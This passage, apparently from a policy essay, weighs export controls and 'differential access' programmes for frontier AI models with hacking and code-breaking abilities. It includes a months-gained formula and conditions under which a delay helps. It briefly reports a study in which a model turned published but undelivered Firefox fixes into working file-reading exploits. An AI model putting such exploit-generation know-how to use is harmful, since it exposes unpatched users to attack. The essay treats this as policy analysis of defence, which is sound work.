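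Code-breaking probably depends on frontier models more than any of these capabilities do. Leading American companies made the most worrying discoveries, partly with models they had not released. Martin reports that Anthropic said in December it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. That restriction could hold for some time if open-weight models remain worse at advanced mathematics than at hacking. But developers of open-weight models have less reason to withhold the ability, and they would not need to tell the NSA what they found.

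Automated AI research also favours whoever has the best model, but a company that copied Anthropic's best research model would still need thousands of chips to run its experiments. Chip controls therefore still limit the danger from automated AI research after similar models have spread, but they do little to stop a criminal who needs a few dozen chips to run a hacking model.

### When a few months are worth having

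Those who favour restrictions can accept this and still argue that a temporary advantage is valuable. Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a "differential access" programme, gave its members such an advantage. By Anthropic's count, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about five months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers a similar tool, and GLM-5.3's users cannot exploit the flaws they repaired in that time on machines that have been updated.

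A control buys only the time between its start and the arrival of an equivalent model that it doesn't cover:

months gained = month an equivalent becomes available − month the control begins

Suppose a company releases a model in January and an open-weight equivalent appears in June. A control that begins on the day of release keeps the capability from attackers for five months. If officials wait until April, the control does so for only two months, and attackers have already had three months with the original. If a second American company releases an uncontrolled equivalent in February, even a control that began in January works for only one month.

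Security fixes can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out what each fix was for and wrote an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a page loaded. It did this for six recent releases, and an attack cost about $1,000 in computing. If Glasswing's members publish thousands of fixes that take weeks to reach users, anyone with a free model can search those fixes for flaws that are still exposed.

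A delay is therefore worth its costs only under fairly strict conditions:

- Nobody outside the control has a comparable model when it begins, including other American companies.
- The people who maintain important software have the restricted model, wherever they live.
- They repair what they find and get the fixes to users quickly after publishing them.
- The developer protects the weights and can detect stolen or shared accounts.
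- The control ends when an uncontrolled model catches up.

Project Glasswing came close to meeting these conditions between April and August. The June order did not, because defenders lost Mythos 5 too.

Governments can check the last condition fairly easily. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2. If they tested every leading open-weight model this quickly, the Commerce Department could compare each one with the models it had restricted and lift any control on a model that an open one already matched. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, but it relied on general benchmarks. Comparing only the restricted ability would be more useful, because a model can be closer to the frontier in that ability than it is overall. GLM-5.2, for example, was two months closer in hacking.
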